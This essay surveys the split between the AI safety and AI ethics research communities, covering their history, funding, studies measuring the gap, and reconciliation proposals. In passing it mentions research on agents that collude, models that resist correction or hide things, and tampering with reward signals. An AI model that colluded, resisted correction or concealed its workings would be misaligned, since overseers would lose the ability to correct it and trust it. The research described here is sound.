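AI ethics developed around academic conferences, mainly the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), both founded in 2018. By July 2025 they had published 937 and 833 papers respectively, according to *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026). In one of the best-known early results, from 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph had error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Gebru lost her job at Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models, and then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute.

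People in AI ethics also disagree about what counts as serious work. *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (2024), based on 75 interviews with researchers, developers and activists, reports that ethics work gained some legitimacy when it relied on automation and measurement, but not when it drew on people's lived experience.

Safety researchers built forums, training programmes and nonprofits. In 2021 they had workshops at the big machine learning conferences but no independent conference, according to *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021), and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh still found no peer-reviewed one in 2025. Many publish first on Less Wrong or on its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. *From Paperclips to Bombs*, a study of Less Wrong posts, reports that most members work in computing and two-thirds are atheists. The site's moderators read every newcomer's first contribution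 before it appears.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how newcomers enter the field. A programme called MATS pairs early-career researchers with mentors, and its applications rose about twentyfold in three years. Much of the field's money comes from donors linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with a given sum. The largest, Coefficient Giving, had put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024 at the time of Transformer's count. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, which makes the article's criticism of the field more credible. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish in ordinary venues. They said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they did not know how to write machine learning papers,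 and that they were too busy.

The two communities also explain failures differently. Suppose a company trains a program on its past hiring decisions and the program rejects women. A safety researcher would tend to say that the company gave the program the wrong objective and look for a better one. An ethics researcher would also ask why the company wanted to automate hiring, whether a rejected applicant can appeal, and who is responsible for the mistake.

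### Ahmed's study of the safety community

In 2024, Shazeda Ahmed, then a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, and her colleagues published the fullest outside study of the safety community, "Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety". Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that as a graduate student at Berkeley she had kept meeting a tightly knit group of people who worried about superintelligence. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried began funding them on a large scale, and she wanted to record the effects of his money. His exchange, FTX, went bankrupt that November and his fund closed, but the community kept growing.

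An epistemic culture is the set of habits by which a group decides what it knows. Ahmed's team studied the AI safety community's epistemic culture ethnographically, observing what members did in four settings: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions for ideas. The team argues that these activities reinforce one another. For example, a student might read *Superintelligence* in a campus club, see forecasts of early AGI on a forum, get career advice from the same circle, and take a job at an AI company, writing papers there for people who arrived by the same route. Members also move into universities and policy organisations, and governments then consult them as experts.

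Some people joined the AI safety community without knowing it. Ahmed said some computer science professors took money from Bankman-Fried's fund to buy time off teaching and thought of it as an ordinary grant. She had also seen forum users advise one another to play down a project's links to effective altruism.

Most research communities recruit students, fund friends and reward work they like, so this account does not show that the safety community's beliefs are false. Ahmed is also a critic of the community, and her team chose not to study AI ethics in the same depth. But there is separate evidence that outsiders rarely check the safety community's work. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim, though nine discussed their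 own limitations. The sample was small and only one person read the papers. Navaie puts the plausible upper limit for the share of papers independently checked at about 28%.

### How much the early disputes explain

The safety community grew directly out of the disputes of 2009–2015. Yudkowsky and Bostrom supplied its central argument, Karnofsky's change of mind brought in its largest funder, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gave its researchers things to test. The community has been distant from universities for just as long. Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics considered alignment "very fringe", which is roughly how Goertzel's colleagues had treated AGI.

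Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the community back further, to a family of movements they group under the acronym TESCREAL. These include transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, the view that the far future matters enormously. They connect these movements to eugenics, because transhumanists hope to replace the human species with an improved one. Torres, who spent ten years in the movement, told Hendrix that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all came out of it, and that people would almost certainly not be talking about AGI today without these ideas.

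The history supports part of this. Hassabis found his first investor through the Singularity Summit, and Musk and Altman had both read Bostrom. But Gubrud arrived at the idea of AGI through arms control. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* adds an older source, cybernetics, the mid-century study of control in machines and animals. Disreputable origins would be a good reason to examine closely what the movement wants for the future, but they have no bearing on whether people could control a machine that improves itself.

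AI ethics mostly has other causes. Bristow and colleagues trace it to work on algorithmic bias, machine ethics, critical theory and the social study of science. Its emergence depended on companies and governments using machine learning on people, which followed from the success of the applied laboratories, rather than on a dispute with Yudkowsky. AI ethics researchers' doubts about superintelligence resemble Andrew Ng's, but they criticised the narrow systems that he defended as useful.

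Open hostility between the two communities is even more recent. Bankman-Fried's money, the release of ChatGPT and the March 2023 letter came within about a year of each other. They gave safety researchers an influence on governments that ethics researchers thought they themselves had earned but never received.

### Measuring the gap

Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tried to measure how separate the communities are. They collected all 102,329 papers published from 2020 to 2025 at 12 conferences on machine learning, language processing, ethics and security, except for the 2025 meetings of two large conferences whose papers were not yet published. They drew up 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords from survey articles in both fields. A language model then checked each paper that matched at least one keyword, leaving 6,442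 papers by 20,690 authors.

Each paper's score was its number of safety keywords divided by its total number of keywords. A paper with three safety keywords and one ethics keyword scored 0.75 and counted as mixed. By this rule, 44.6% of the papers were purely about safety, 45.9% were purely about ethics, and 9.5% were mixed.

Roytburg and Miller then drew a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers and linked coauthors. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. About as many authors used only safety keywords as used only ethics keywords, so random pairing among them would give about 50%, which means the gap is real. But 51% of the authors in the network had used keywords from both lists, which is surprising if the two communities are isolated. That figure may exaggerate the overlap, because a single stray keyword was enough to count an author as mixed.

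They also looked at the shortest chains of co-authors connecting a safety author to an ethics author, and at how many of these chains ran through the best-connected people. To see what chance would produce, they shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels among the same authors, and separately rewired the links at random.

| Share of safety–ethics chains that pass through | Real network | Shuffled labels | Rewired links |
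|---|---|---|---|
| the top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| the top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| the top 1%, after removing the 100 best-connected authors | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| the top 5%, after removing the same 100 | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |

Roytburg and Miller conclude that contact between the fields is fragile and depends on a small elite. The table supports this only weakly. The top 1% carry nearly as many chains when the labels are random, and their share falls to zero in the random networks too. Most of the effect arises because a few people in any field write a great many papers. Their test of distance is better evidence, since chains of up to five co-authors connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, against 21.5% when the labels were random.

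Co-authorship also records only who writes papers together, so it would miss a safety researcher who reads FAccT papers but never writes one. Without a similar figure for other pairs of specialities, such as vision and language research, it is unclear whether 83.1% is unusual. The study left out preprints and forum posts, where much of the community Ahmed described publishes, so it may understate how separate that core is.

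### A broader field than two camps

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) describe AI safety very differently in *AI Safety for Everyone*, based on what researchers publish under that name. In November 2023 they searched two large databases of mostly peer-reviewed work for AI papers that also used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They added papers connected to 11 influential ones, screened 2,783 papers in total, and kept 383.

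Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the papers into eight groups by the risk each one addressed. The largest group dealt with noisy data and unusual inputs, such as a classifier that fails when some of its training labels are wrong. The smallest, "undesirable behavior", contained the subjects closest to the old disputes, including whether a machine would let people correct it and what happens when an agent can rewrite its own code. Most of the work resembled ordinary safety engineering in aviation or medicine. They conclude that treating AI safety as the study of extinction risk shuts out many people who already do it, and gives anyone who doubts that risk a reason to resist safety measures.

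Their result is partly due to their search terms, since "robust" is a common word in papers on routine machine learning. They also left out Less Wrong, the Alignment Forum, and most preprints, so they and Ahmed studied different things. There is a small, close community worried about superintelligence within a much larger field of engineers who mostly do not discuss it.

Bristow and colleagues also object to the two-camp picture because people disagree about many questions, including how soon AI will do most paid work, whether companies gain from talk of extinction, and whether anyone should release powerful models openly. As in the disputes around 2010, a person's answer to one question does not determine their answers to the others. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, want many of the same safeguards as safety researchers. Bristow and colleagues dislike the vocabulary too, since bias, a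 "near-term" problem, will probably last for decades, while loss of control, a "long-term" problem, could arrive within ten years. Using "safety" for only one camp's concerns also suggests that a wrongful arrest caused by a face-recognition error is not a safety problem.

They do find real differences. Safety researchers tend towards utilitarian values and count everyone's interests, including those of future people, while ethics researchers give priority to people who are already badly off. The deepest disagreement is probably about how likely an uncontrollable AI is.

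### Does talk of extinction distract from present harm?

The main criticism of the safety community is that it diverts attention and money from people whom AI is hurting now. *Nature* made this criticism in a 2023 headline, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*: "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Expert views about missing AI narratives* describes interviews in which experts said much the same before ChatGPT.

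Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the charge of distraction on the public. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants. The first, in February, had 3,000 Americans, the second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Participants each read five news headlines, with opening text, about either existential risk, immediate harms or benefits, except for a control group that read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the answers.

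The existential-risk headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Ratings for immediate harms such as bias and misinformation also rose, by 0.18 and 0.12 respectively, although the smaller rise could be due to chance after correcting for the many hypotheses tested. Participants in every group thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

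In the second study, however, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction, and the larger third study found no such drop.

These experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people stop caring about bias. But the main result rests on separate ratings of each risk, so participants could rate them all highly, while a legislator with limited time for AI has to choose among them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point. It accepts the result for individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulation.

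*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) breaks the charge that talk of extinction distracts from present harms into four claims: that such talk raises investment in AI, lets executives dominate policy, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future risks. The team, which is not neutral because Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, found little support for any of them. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold to $25.2 billion, but the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. The team conceded that some trade-offs exist, because removing bias from a dataset may do nothing to prevent loss of control.

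*Whose Safety?* (2026) gives the critics a stronger example in the frameworks that leading AI companies publish to list which dangerous abilities in a model would oblige them to act. These frameworks grew out of worries about catastrophe, and their conditions for action leave out the everyday harms that AI does to Black people. Companies do sometimes act on present harms without a framework, as Google did in 2024 when it switched off Gemini's image generator after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures. But Google was responding to embarrassment, which many people harmed by a biased system have no way to cause.

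Whether AI safety took money away from AI ethics is harder to judge. Jacob Metcalf of the research institute Data & Society told Hendrix that groups linked to effective altruism spend $10 million a year on fellowships in Congress. Those donors gave because they feared AGI. Otherwise, they might have funded malaria nets or pandemic research rather than studies of bias. But congressional offices have limited places, so a fellow who works on extinction may well displace someone who would have worked on another issue.

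Even if concern about losing control of AI does distract from present harms, whether that distraction is justified depends on how likely loss of control is. If the chance is negligible, any attention it gets is wasted, but if it is one in ten, as the median respondent in the latest AI Impacts survey estimated, moving some attention from present harms could be right. The charge of distraction therefore only persuades people who already think the chance is small.

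### Proposals for reconciliation

In 2018 Seth Baum, who had won one of the grants that followed the Puerto Rico conference, argued that people concerned with near-term AI and people concerned with long-term AI should stop quarrelling. He wanted them to work together against the indifference of researchers who built AI for its intellectual interest and did not consider its effects on society. He thought better professional norms, technical work and policy could serve both groups, and he expected that stressing near-term AI would often be useful because more people cared about it. In 2019 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of Cambridge, called the division between near and long term a mistake and asked for more work on the connections between the two.

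Others looked for those connections in the research itself. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that many principles relevant to human survival have present-day counterparts in safety and ethics, where the two fields could collaborate. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) suggests ways existing systems could worsen other threats to humanity without AGI.

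These proposals treat the dispute as mainly about time horizons, but by 2023 it no longer was. Researchers are unlikely to want a joint project with a community that they believe rests on eugenics, or with one that has called their colleagues' fears a fetish.

*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) counts any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI as AI safety, so work on bias and privacy belongs to it as fully as work on rogue agents. This definition would help decide whom a government invites to a meeting on AI safety, but not how to divide a budget, since people would still have to compare a certain harm to some people with an uncertain harm to everyone.

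Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) offer the most detailed plan for handling the divide. They distinguish four approaches: attacking the other side, ignoring it, working alongside it without engaging, and "critical bridging", which means stating disagreements openly while working together where possible. They recommend bridging problems first and leave it to others to reconcile the communities and their moral views.

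To find shared problems, they compared 1,770 papers from FAccT and AIES with 1,780 safety papers, which they took from their earlier review and from 35 laboratories and groups. They labelled the risks in each title and abstract and found seven areas that both fields study:

- explaining what AI systems do
- systems whose designers specified the wrong requirements
- unreliable benchmarks and results that others cannot reproduce
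- weak governance
- secrecy about training data
- systems that meet conditions unlike those they trained on
- malicious use

Each community studied some problems that the other paid little attention to. Ethics researchers examined automated management at work and people who cannot appeal against a machine's decision, while safety researchers examined groups of agents that collude and outsiders who tamper with an agent's reward signal.

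AI safety and AI ethics can use the same word, such as "explanation", for different problems. Someone denied a loan by a bank's program needs a reason she can act on, such as a debt to pay off. A safety researcher wants to know which calculations inside the network produced an answer, partly to catch a model that is hiding something. An explanation that helps one of them might be useless to the other.

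The study also found that the language of the two fields has become more alike, mostly because safety papers have come to read more like ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose more similar. One person did the labelling, using only titles and abstracts, and the list of laboratories was their own choice.

Roytburg and Miller propose more practical steps. One is a test that a model passes only if it both resists attempts to trick it into harmful answers and treats different groups of people fairly. Another is to audit for bias using the safety field's tools for looking inside networks. They also want conference sessions that require technical and social scientists to write together.

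Belfield's *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) reviewed six years of campaigns by AI workers and researchers over how their employers and governments used AI. He attributed their successes to a shared culture and high demand for scarce talent. If he is right, the split between AI safety and AI ethics gives both sides less power over the companies they distrust, which is a practical reason to try to reconcile them.

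Roytburg and Miller presented their results at a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which exists to bring the two fields together. They note that its call for papers still tends to put safety and ethics in separate tracks.
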